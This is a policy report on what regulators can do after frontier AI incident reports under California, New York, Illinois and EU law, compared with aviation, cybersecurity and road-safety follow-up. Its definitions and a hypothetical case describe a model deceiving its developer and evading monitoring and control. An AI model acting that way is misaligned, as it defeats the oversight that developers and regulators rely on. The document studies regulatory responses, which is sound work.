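# What regulators can do after a frontier AI incident report

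## What an agency can do once it holds an incident report

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws requiring developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents to a public authority. In California the reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). In New York they will go to DIGIT, an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, and in Illinois to both the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (IEMA-OHS). In the EU they go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so there have been no reports or follow-up under either yet.

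An authority that receives a report may want to question the developer, bring in another agency, warn other companies that face the same risk, or order a repair. A follow-up power is anything the authority may lawfully do because of a report, or after one, beyond receiving and reading it.

### What a first report contains

These powers matter because the first report contains so little information. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires Cal OES's reporting mechanism to include four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as one, a short and plain statement describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* include the same four items, but the Illinois act's list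 of what the developer itself must disclose leaves out internal use.

None of the items covers the cause of the incident, whether the model is still running, or what the developer has done about it. The lists are minimums, and an agency could add questions to its form, but a developer could skip them and still supply everything the statute names. Since the initial deadlines run from 72 hours to 15 days, developers will often file before they understand what happened. In all three states, a developer that learns more after filing may send an amended report but does not have to.

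The EU's rule for high-risk AI systems (those used in sensitive areas such as policing, or as safety components of products) is stricter on this point. Article 73 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, lets a provider file an incomplete report first, to be followed by a complete one. The provider must also investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action.

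California's lawmakers expected the state to act on the reports it received. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes the reporting mechanism as a way to have severe events "tracked and addressed in a timely manner", and the findings in the California Legislature's act say that reports let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". New York's findings repeat that sentence almost word for word, but say only that the government can "monitor effectively". An agency can't do much monitoring, assessing or responding with four items of information, so it has to be able to find out more.

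### Which events a developer must report

The three state laws share their main definitions. A *frontier model* is a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones face a civil penalty for failing to report.

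*Catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident on a very large scale: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count toward the billion. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

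- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A *critical safety incident*, the thing a developer must report, is any of four events:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), or their modification or exfiltration, resulting in death or bodily injury;
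- harm that occurs because a catastrophic risk has become reality;
- a loss of control over a frontier model that kills or physically injures someone;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

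Deception of the developer is the only category of incident that is reportable without any harm, and it also leaves the most to judgment. The developer's own staff first decide whether a model's conduct shows *materially increased* catastrophic risk, and if they conclude that it doesn't, the company files nothing. Members of the public can also submit reports, but the agencies are only required to review those from developers.

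The EU AI Act defines a *serious incident* by the harm that results. Article 3(49), as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers any incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations under Union law that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

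The EU definition is in most respects much wider than the American one. It has no threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, and it includes harm caused indirectly. A recruitment system that unlawfully rejects women could produce a serious incident in the EU, but the state laws would not require its developer to report it. An autonomous cyberattack that cost its victims $10 million could amount to serious harm to property under the EU definition. Under the state laws, the attack would be far too small to count as a catastrophe, so it would be reportable only if it also involved an injury or the deception of the developer.

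If a model hides its conduct from its developer and hurts nobody, that can count as a critical safety incident under California law, but it doesn't fit the wording of Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) uses a separate term, "AI hazard", for an event that is only potentially harmful.

That guidance doesn't settle the matter for frontier models, because the draft covers only Article 73 and high-risk systems, as Freshfields points out. A separate duty, in Article 55(1)(c), requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the EU's class for the most capable models, to inform the AI Office of serious incidents. The Commission published a reporting template for this duty on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.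 The template follows Commitment 9 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can use to show compliance. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that Commitment 9 applies across a model's whole lifecycle, not just at deployment. So the duty probably covers an event inside the company, but it may well not if the event caused no harm.

### A hypothetical report

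An invented case makes it easier to compare what the authorities can do. A large frontier developer, active in all three states and in the EU, uses one of its frontier models for ordinary internal work, outside any test. Its staff discover that the model has deceived them about what it was doing and evaded the company's monitoring, and they conclude that the way it did so shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Nobody is hurt and no property is damaged. The model escaped monitoring through a weakness in software that other developers also use.

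In the three states, this is a critical safety incident in the deception category. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software only if the model did not materially contribute, and here the model's own conduct is the problem. The developer files on time. In its report, it gives the date, cites the deception category, states in two sentences that a model misled staff and avoided monitoring during internal work, and ticks the box for internal use.

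That report could comply with the rules and still not name the shared software. The agency would then not know that other companies were exposed, which is arguably the most urgent fact about the incident.

### Five follow-up powers

An agency that holds an incident report might have any of five powers, listed roughly from weakest to strongest: to ask for more information, to compel it, to refer the matter to another body, to warn others, and to require changes or seek penalties. How useful each power is depends on who holds it, what triggers it, what happens if the developer refuses, and who learns of the result.

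**Asking.** Any agency that receives a report can call the developer and ask which software failed. It needs no special trigger, and the answer stays with the agency unless the agency passes it on. New York and Illinois make this easier by requiring large developers to name a contact person responsible for receiving official inquiries. But the state laws set no penalty for ignoring a follow-up question. The violations they do penalize include failing to report an incident, failing to transmit a required document, making certain false statements and departing from the developer's own published safety framework. New York's office could narrow this gap because it can make rules requiring post-incident information.

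A large developer may face no penalty for ignoring an informal question, but if it answers, it could face a civil penalty for lying. All three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

US state authorities usually compel a developer to provide information by issuing an *investigative subpoena*, a formal demand for documents or testimony made before any lawsuit. An attorney general or an agency with its own investigative powers typically issues it, usually because it suspects a breach of a law it enforces. If the developer refuses, the authority can ask a court to order compliance. The material normally goes only to the investigators, at least until they bring a case. None of the three frontier AI laws gives subpoena power to the agency that receives incident reports.

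The Commission's counterpart is the *request for information* under Article 91 of the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could use such requests, along with access to models and recalls, from 2 August 2026. Powers to compel often have steps built into them. For instance, national authorities that supervise high-risk systems in the EU can obtain source code only on a reasoned request, when they need it to assess whether the system conforms to the Act, and after tests and audits based on the provider's documentation have proved insufficient.

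A **referral** passes a report, or a suspected violation, to another authority that can act on it. The agency holding the report decides whether to refer it, and the developer has no say. The recipient may do nothing. All three state laws allow some form of referral, and New York's office must at least consider sending reports to the attorney general. The laws do not require anyone to tell the developer about a referral. The public is also unlikely to hear of it, because the reports are exempt from the states' public-records laws.

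The agency that receives the hypothetical report can refer it to a body with stronger powers. But if the agency has only the four items on the form to pass on, that body will know no more about the incident than the agency does.

**Warning.** An *advisory* tells the public or an industry about a hazard and recommends action, but it is not binding. Many public agencies can issue one whenever they judge that others are exposed. Because an advisory is meant to be widely known, describing a weakness before anyone has repaired it may help people who want to exploit it. The incident report may also contain trade secrets that an advisory could reveal.

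The state laws contain little about warning other developers. They list governmental bodies as the recipients of incident reports and require an annual public report of anonymized, aggregated information. An exemption from public-records laws lets an agency withhold a report from people who request it, but does not forbid the agency to speak about it. However, each law also requires officials to limit access to "any reports related to internal use of frontier models". The phrase appears in a passage about developers' periodic risk assessments, but read literally it could also cover an incident report about internal use. In the hypothetical case, a cautious official might take it as a reason to say nothing to the other companies that run the faulty software.

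**Requiring changes or seeking penalties.** An authority with this power can order a developer to fix a problem or to restrict or withdraw a model. The broadest version is a *binding directive*, which orders everyone in a defined class to fix a stated hazard by a stated time. In the hypothetical case, a directive could apply to every developer that uses the shared software. The AI Act gives national authorities a narrower power over real-world tests of high-risk systems. An authority that learns of a serious incident can suspend or end the test, or require the provider to change any aspect of it. It must give its grounds and explain how to challenge the decision.

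Penalties require a violation, not just an incident. Under the state laws, only the attorney general can sue for the main civil penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. A developer owes no penalty for even an alarming incident if it reports the incident on time, tells the truth and follows its own safety framework. The hypothetical developer might be vulnerable over its framework, which must describe how the company manages risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. An attorney general could ask whether the company did what it had described. The developer could contest the claim in court, where the proceedings would ordinarily be public.

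### Powers in the AI laws and powers under general law

Some follow-up powers come from the frontier AI laws themselves, which name an authority and specify what it may do with a report. Other powers predate those laws. For example, attorneys general who enforce consumer-protection law and police forces that investigate computer crime can still use the powers of inquiry they already had.

The state legislatures deliberately left this second group alone. Each act provides that its duties add to those under other laws and do "not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". This clause preserves the powers an authority already had but grants no new ones. A state authority may therefore still be able to subpoena an AI developer even if the AI law never mentions subpoenas.

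General powers are also limited by subject. A consumer-protection inquiry usually requires some suspicion that a business has treated consumers deceptively or unfairly. The hypothetical incident took place inside the company and involved no customer, so an attorney general might struggle to justify such an inquiry. A suspected breach of the AI law itself, such as a late report or a neglected safety framework, would be a stronger basis for investigating. In either case, the attorney general must first learn of the incident. In Illinois, the developer must send the report directly to the attorney general. In California and New York, the attorney general will learn of it only if the agency that received the report passes it on or the news gets out some other way.

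## How aviation, cybersecurity and road-safety agencies follow up reports

Long before the frontier AI laws, US agencies had powers to act after incidents involving aircraft, government computer networks and cars. Agencies have used these powers when they knew little about what had gone wrong, and in one case when the company had left out the most important fact.

### Airworthiness directives

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) often learns of a defect from the manufacturer, which must report certain failures and malfunctions within 24 hours of establishing that they occurred. If the defect is dangerous, the FAA can issue an *airworthiness directive*, a legally enforceable rule for aircraft, engines, propellers and installed equipment.

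Under Part 39 of the federal aviation regulations, published in eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, the FAA issues a directive when it finds that a product is unsafe and that the same problem "is likely to exist or develop" in others built to the same type design, which is the approved design for every aircraft of a model. A wing that cracked because the design put too much load on one bolt would meet this test, since the whole fleet is at risk. If a mechanic damaged the wing by dropping a tool on it, that aircraft would be unsafe, but the test wouldn't be met because the FAA would have no reason to expect the same damage elsewhere.

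The FAA doesn't have to show that anyone broke a rule, or even that an accident has happened, whereas the penalties in the state AI laws all depend on a violation.

The FAA ordinarily issues airworthiness directives through public rulemaking under the Administrative Procedure Act (Government Publishing Office). It proposes a directive, takes comments, usually for 45 days, and then issues a final rule. It publishes the rule in the Federal Register as an amendment to section 39.13 of its regulations (AviationPros, *What's an Airworthiness Directive?*, 2024). The EU's aviation regulator also publishes proposed directives for comment (SKYbrary, *Airworthiness Directive*).

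The FAA can skip the comment period when a danger is urgent. It sends an emergency directive to the owners and operators of the affected aircraft, who must comply as soon as they receive it, and publishes the text in the Federal Register afterwards. The Administrative Procedure Act allows this when an agency has good cause to find that prior notice would be impracticable or contrary to the public interest.

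Either kind of directive binds the operator. According to a draft FAA manual, once a directive is in force, "no person may operate a product" it covers except as it requires. Each flight that breaks the directive is a separate violation. A directive can require an inspection, a repair, a new part, a change to the flight manual or a limit on how crews fly the aircraft. An operator with a better way to fix the problem can ask the FAA to approve it.

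For hazards that don't meet the test, the FAA can issue an advisory called a Special Airworthiness Information Bulletin. In December 2018 it issued one recommending that operators of several Boeing models check the locking feature on their fuel control switches. After an Air India Boeing 787 crashed at Ahmedabad in June 2025, Indian investigators wrote in their preliminary report that the airline had not carried out the inspections because the bulletin was advisory. They did not find that the locking feature had caused the crash, but the case shows that an airline can treat a recommendation as optional for more than six years without breaking any rule.

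### Investigators recommend and regulators order

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), rather than the FAA, leads US aviation accident investigations. It is an independent federal agency that can inspect wreckage, question witnesses and issue subpoenas. It determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it cannot order an airline or a manufacturer to adopt them. When it addresses a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal.

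One advantage of this division is that the NTSB can criticize the FAA for approving a dangerous design without having to defend an approval of its own. Congress also barred litigants from using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, to keep the board's investigations focused on causes rather than liability. The disadvantage is that the agency that knows most about an accident has to persuade another agency to act.

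An agency that receives AI incident reports could play either role. If it can only analyze the reports and pass them on, it resembles the NTSB but lacks the NTSB's power to issue subpoenas.

### The 737 MAX, November 2018 to March 2019

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high. An automatic system called MCAS, which Boeing had added to the MAX, responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

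Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about the problem on 6 November. The next day, nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive for the 737-8 and 737-9. The agency cited a Boeing analysis showing that a single false sensor reading could lead to repeated nose-down commands, and found that the condition was likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. The FAA's findings met both parts of the test before investigators had established why Lion Air's aircraft had crashed.

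The FAA ordered a modest change. Operators had three days to add instructions to the flight manual for recognizing the problem and using an existing procedure, which included switching off the electric motor that moves the horizontal stabilizer. The directive did not name MCAS or require changes to the software, and it let the aircraft keep flying, although the FAA described it as an interim action.

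The FAA had evidence that the revised procedure would not be enough in the long run. In a December 2018 internal risk analysis, its staff estimated that without a fix the 737 MAX fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA decided that the procedure would keep the risk acceptable while Boeing rewrote the software. A House of Representatives committee published the crash estimate a year later.

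On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. MCAS had again acted on a false reading from one sensor. The pilots cut power to the stabilizer motor, as the procedure required, but could not move the stabilizer by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Investigators still disagree about how much the crew contributed. The NTSB accepted that MCAS was a cause but argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures properly. That is a partial defense of the directive, but it also means the fleet's safety had depended on pilots performing a difficult procedure correctly within minutes.

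China grounded the MAX on 11 March and the EU's regulator suspended it on 12 March, while the FAA maintained that it had no basis for doing the same. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March through a separate legal instrument, an emergency order of prohibition, citing new evidence from the crash site and satellite data on the aircraft's path.

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air crash |
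| 6 November 2018 | Boeing's bulletin to airlines |
| 7 November 2018 | FAA's emergency directive: revise the flight manual within three days |
| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines crash |
| 11–12 March 2019 | China and the EU ground the aircraft |
| 13 March 2019 | FAA grounds the aircraft |

The FAA therefore had the authority and a reason to act in November 2018, and it could act quickly. But it misjudged how dangerous MCAS was, and it had relied heavily on Boeing to assess that danger. In a January 2021 agreement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS while the agency was assessing what MAX pilots needed to know.

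The FAA followed its ordinary procedure for the permanent repair. It proposed a directive in August 2020, took comments, and issued the final version on 18 November 2020, when it also lifted the grounding. Operators had to install new software, test the sensors and make a check flight before each aircraft carried passengers again. The NTSB, which can recommend changes but not impose them, had sent the FAA seven recommendations in September 2019, mostly about the assumptions manufacturers make when they predict how pilots will react to a failure.

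### CISA's orders to federal agencies

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, can issue orders as drastic as an aviation regulator's order to ground aircraft, but only to other parts of the government.

The U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents* provides for two kinds of order. A binding operational directive, defined as "a compulsory direction to an agency", can set lasting security requirements or deal with urgent risks. An emergency directive is issued in response to a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or incident that poses a substantial threat to an agency's information security. The Secretary of Homeland Security can use it to order the head of an agency to take "any lawful action" with an information system to protect it.

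Under the statute, the Secretary must give reasons for an emergency directive, state how long it will last, choose the least intrusive means and keep the period as short as practicable. The directive cannot cover national security systems or the sensitive systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It can cover a system that a contractor runs on an agency's behalf, but the order still goes to the agency.

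CISA used the power on 13 December 2020, the day the public learned that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. It ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions immediately and report back by noon the next day. SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 of its customers had installed the compromised updates, and most of them were outside the federal government. CISA could not order those customers to disconnect Orion and could only issue an alert. On 17 December it warned that the intrusion posed a "grave risk" to governments and private organizations.

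CISA could order federal civilian agencies to patch their own copies of the faulty software. But, as with the bank, it could not order the hypothetical AI developer in the previous section, or its competitors, to do anything.

CISA has trouble getting even other federal agencies to follow its directives. In December 2024, it ordered them to adopt secure settings for cloud services such as email. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that 88 of 102 agencies had not put all the mandatory policies in place by the June 2025 deadline, and 78 still had not in February 2026 (Starks, 2026, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*). Some were missing basic protections such as multifactor authentication.

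These figures are based on a strict measure, since an agency that adopted all but one of the policies counts as having failed. But agencies missed simpler steps too. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS OIG Says CISA Cannot Enforce SCuBA Requirements* (2026), 40 did not submit a full inventory of their cloud accounts on time, and 53 were late installing the required assessment tools. CISA had run more than 80 outreach sessions and helped 17 organizations with setup. When agencies still fell behind, it sent them alerts and reported them to the White House Office of Management and Budget.

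CISA can issue orders, but the inspector general concluded that it lacks the authority to compel compliance, and most agencies missed the deadline. The inspector general made no recommendations because the gap lies in the law. Enforcement belongs to the budget office, whose director can hold agencies accountable under Title 44, including by recommending changes to their technology budgets.

Follow-up can be effective. In a 2020 review, the congressional auditor GAO counted eight binding operational directives that the Department of Homeland Security had issued since 2015. Some ordered agencies to fix critical vulnerabilities that the department had found by scanning their systems, so it could check the fixes itself by scanning again.

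### CIRCIA's route from a request to a subpoena

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) gave CISA the power to compel private companies to report cyber incidents. The act covers organizations in sectors such as energy, finance and health care, and CISA's rules are to specify which ones. The U.S. Code's *Required reporting of certain cyber incidents* requires a covered organization to report a qualifying incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

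If CISA suspects that an organization has failed to report, the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* lays down a sequence:

1. **Request.** CISA's director needs reason to believe that the organization had a reportable incident, or paid a ransom, and did not report it as required. The reason can come from press coverage or from information the government already holds. The director may then ask the organization for information to confirm what happened.
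2. **Time to answer.** The organization has 72 hours.
3. **Subpoena.** If it gives no answer or an inadequate one, the director may issue a subpoena for the missing report's contents and for information needed to assess the effects on national security, the economy or public health and safety. The director must take this decision personally and cannot delegate it.
4. **Referral.** If the organization defies the subpoena, the director may refer the matter to the US Attorney General, who can sue in a federal district court to enforce it.
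5. **Contempt.** The court may punish continued refusal as contempt.

Before using these powers, CISA's director must consider how hard it was to tell whether the incident was reportable and whether the organization knew the agency's reporting procedures. The powers do not apply to state and local governments. Each year CISA must also publish the number of requests and subpoenas it has issued.

The U.S. Code protects organizations that report incidents to CISA. No federal, state, local or tribal government may regulate or penalize an organization using information obtained solely through its report, unless the agency lets companies meet its own reporting rules by filing with CISA. The report is also exempt from freedom-of-information laws, and nobody can use it as evidence in court or before a regulator. The same applies to drafts and other documents the organization created solely to prepare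 the report. Ordinary business records are not protected, so a regulator that learns of the incident another way can still demand the server logs and build a case on them.

These protections give an organization a reason to cooperate early. If it answers the director's initial request, the law protects its answer as if it had been in a report. But if the organization waits for a subpoena, the director may give the information it provides to the Attorney General or a federal regulator, who may use it for prosecution or enforcement. The later dispute over stronger powers for AI regulators is partly about whether such compulsion discourages candor.

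The subpoena is meant for organizations that fail to respond, so one that files a complete report on time never faces it. If an agency in Cal OES's position received a report that was on time but short on detail, copying this procedure alone would help it little. CIRCIA deals with such reports mainly by requiring more information at the start. A report must describe, where applicable, the vulnerabilities that the attackers exploited, and the organization must send a supplement if it learns something substantial and new. The state AI laws don't require that description or a supplement.

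When a report arrives, CISA must immediately review whether the incident is connected to an ongoing threat or vulnerability and, where applicable, quickly send anonymized warnings and defensive measures to those who need them. The director must develop principles on when and how to share information about unpatched weaknesses, and CISA must follow them when a warning describes one.

None of this is in effect yet, because CIRCIA left the details to a rule that CISA has not finalized. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover about 316,000 organizations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). It missed the statutory deadline of October 2025, then its targets of May and September 2026. A lapse in Department of Homeland Security funding delayed CISA's public meetings until June 2026, when more than 1,200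 people took part, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026).

CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The review was still pending on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), and the rule's final contents and effective date were unknown. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the likely date. So at the end of 2026, more than four years after Congress passed the act, there is no record of how companies respond to CIRCIA's subpoenas.

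### Cruise's incomplete report

Road-safety agencies have dealt with a company that reported a crash on time but left out an essential fact. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

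Cruise briefed officials the next day. It also filed a written report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, which had required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021. That report and a follow-up ten days after the crash described the impact but omitted the dragging. Lawyers Cruise later hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company's meetings with regulators on 3 October. They concluded that staff had intended to rely on a video to show what happened, but that connection problems had interfered with the showing and nobody had pointed out what the video contained.

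The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, learned of the dragging from another government agency and obtained the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment with immediate effect, on the grounds that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless operations nationwide.

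By then NHTSA had opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. In early November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software that controlled the cars' response after a collision. Under US vehicle-safety law, a manufacturer that recalls a vehicle must fix the defect for free. NHTSA can order a recall if the company resists, which helps explain why companies usually recall vehicles themselves.

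The penalties took longer:

- In June 2024 the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, approved a penalty of $112,500 for withholding information about the crash.
- On 30 September 2024 NHTSA announced a settlement in which Cruise paid $1.5 million for its incomplete reports and accepted at least two years of additional reporting about its operations.
- On 14 November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

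These add up to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company on which General Motors had spent billions. The suspension cost Cruise far more, because it could not carry paying passengers in driverless cars in California. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to compete. The crash was not the only reason, but Cruise had never recovered its former position.

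The DMV could follow up incident reports without a special power because it already controlled the permit, and its rules let it suspend one for misrepresentation as well as for danger. It learned of the omission only because another agency knew more. If Cruise had given every agency the same partial account and no video had existed, the DMV might have accepted the report as complete.

### What made these powers work

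Each successful order covered an identifiable product. The FAA could identify the aircraft it was grounding by their approved design, CISA could list the compromised versions of Orion, and Cruise could count the cars that carried the faulty software. A frontier model is harder to specify because its developer can retrain it, or change the software around it, without changing its name. The shared software in the hypothetical incident would be easier to specify if someone told the agency which software it was.

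The authorities also knew whom to contact. The FAA keeps a register of aircraft and their owners, and CISA has a list of federal agencies, though it has no complete list of the private companies running a given piece of software. Suspending Cruise's permits took all its driverless cars off California's roads because Cruise operated them itself. Similarly, an order to an AI developer would cover every copy of a model that runs only on the developer's own servers. If the developer has published the model's weights, the order would not affect copies that other people have downloaded.

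Technical staff matter most when the company's account is wrong or too optimistic. FAA engineers could estimate the number of future MAX crashes, but they depended on Boeing for much of what they knew about MCAS, and the agency settled for a change to the manual. In the Cruise case, officials could check the written report against a recording. An AI agency would need logs of what a model did and staff who can interpret them.

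The authority needs a sanction that it can apply. An airline cannot legally fly an aircraft that fails to comply with a directive, and California's DMV could suspend Cruise's permits immediately. But CISA could only send reminders to the agencies that ignored its cloud directive and report them to the budget office. Eight months after the deadline, 78 of the 102 agencies still had not complied.

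## California, 2024–2025: a duty to review and a power to pass reports on

California's Department of Motor Vehicles could act against Cruise within weeks because it controlled the company's permits. No California agency issues permits for frontier models, and the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, splits incident follow-up between two offices. Cal OES receives the developer's report, but the law gives it no express power to investigate. The attorney general can investigate and sue but may never see the report. An earlier draft had the attorney general both receive the reports and act on them.

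### What SB 1047 would have allowed

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his first attempt, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable measures to prevent critical harm. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

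Under SB 53, the attorney general could have responded to an incident by requesting unredacted copies of the safety records that the bill required, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025. The attorney general could also have asked a court for damages, including punitive damages, or for an injunction, such as an order to stop using a model.

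If a model caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, its developer could have owed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offense. For a model that took $100 million of computing power to train, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million.

SB 1047 also set a standard for the models themselves. After a serious incident, the attorney general could have argued that the model was too dangerous to release. SB 53 has no such standard, so the attorney general has to find some other breach.

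Newsom's veto doesn't explain why SB 53 gave the state weaker powers after an incident than SB 1047 would have. In the passages the committee quotes, he objected that SB 1047 covered only the most expensive models, applied strict standards even to their basic functions, and wasn't based on evidence about how AI was developing. He did not object to the attorney general's powers, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable." He then appointed a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency and incident reporting. Wiener built SB 53 around those recommendations.

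### From the attorney general to Cal OES

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 required developers to send incident reports to the attorney general, who had to review them and was the only official who could sue over a violation. The committee doubted that this would work in an emergency. It noted that New York's bill required reports within 72 hours, while California's allowed 15 days, and asked whether the attorney general was the right authority to respond to an imminent threat. Wiener agreed to an amendment requiring developers to tell law enforcement about such threats within 24 hours.

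He also agreed to let the attorney general pass reports to the governor, the Legislature, state agencies and the federal government. The committee worried that if only the attorney general could read the reports, officials who could respond to a danger might overlook it.

Even this draft gave the attorney general no express power to question a developer about its report. But the same office would have received the report and enforced the law, so nobody would have had to decide whether to pass the report to the enforcer.

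By September the bill sent the reports to Cal OES instead. In a second analysis, for a hearing on 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 13 ways the Legislature had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The list does not include the move to Cal OES, and the committee did not explain the move. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the vote of the full Assembly, repeats the list and also gives no reason for the move.

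Speed probably doesn't explain the switch from the attorney general to Cal OES, because the committee raised the same concern about both. In July it wrote that law enforcement could respond quickly in ways the attorney general might not be able to, and in September it repeated the sentence with Cal OES in place of the attorney general. Cal OES may have seemed a natural place to send reports of dangerous incidents because it coordinates the state's response to disasters, but that is a guess.

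| | July 2025 draft, with the committee's amendments | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives and reviews incident reports | Attorney general | Cal OES |
| Who may pass them on | Attorney general | Attorney general or Cal OES |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030, with a summary sent to the attorney general | None |
| Who can change which developers the law covers | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, after recommendations from the Department of Technology |
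| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property loss | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Deception of the developer outside a test | Always reportable | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
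| A model reaching one of the developer's own danger thresholds for the first time | Reportable | Not reportable |

The Legislature therefore reduced both what the state would learn and what it could do in response. Annual independent audits would have given the attorney general a source of information besides the developer. The auditor would have checked whether the developer had followed its own safety protocol and noted any part that was too unclear to check.

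The final law is tougher than the July draft in one respect. Under the draft, the $10 million maximum applied only to a repeated, knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. An unknowing violation that endangered nobody carried a penalty of at most $10,000, and a first offender had 30 days to correct it without paying anything. The final law drops this grace period and sets a single limit of $1 million, with the amount depending on the violation's severity.

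The cost estimate suggests that legislators expected Cal OES to read reports rather than investigate incidents. The California Legislature analysis cites an estimate that Cal OES might need a few million dollars a year to receive summaries of developers' internal risk assessments, review incident reports, write annual reports and, if warranted, adopt regulations. The estimate doesn't list investigating incidents.

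### What the law tells Cal OES to do

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its rules on incident reports are in section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces.

**Deadlines.** A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. That authority need not be Cal OES. The committee understood the two duties to be separate, so a developer could alert the police on the first day and still have two weeks to file with Cal OES.

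**Amended reports.** The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that a developer might not know all the facts within 15 days. The law partly addresses this objection by letting the developer file a very short first report and amend it later, though it doesn't require an amendment.

Cal OES must review developers' reports, but the section sets no deadline for the review and no requirements for what it should involve. Cal OES doesn't have to reach a conclusion or reply to the developer.

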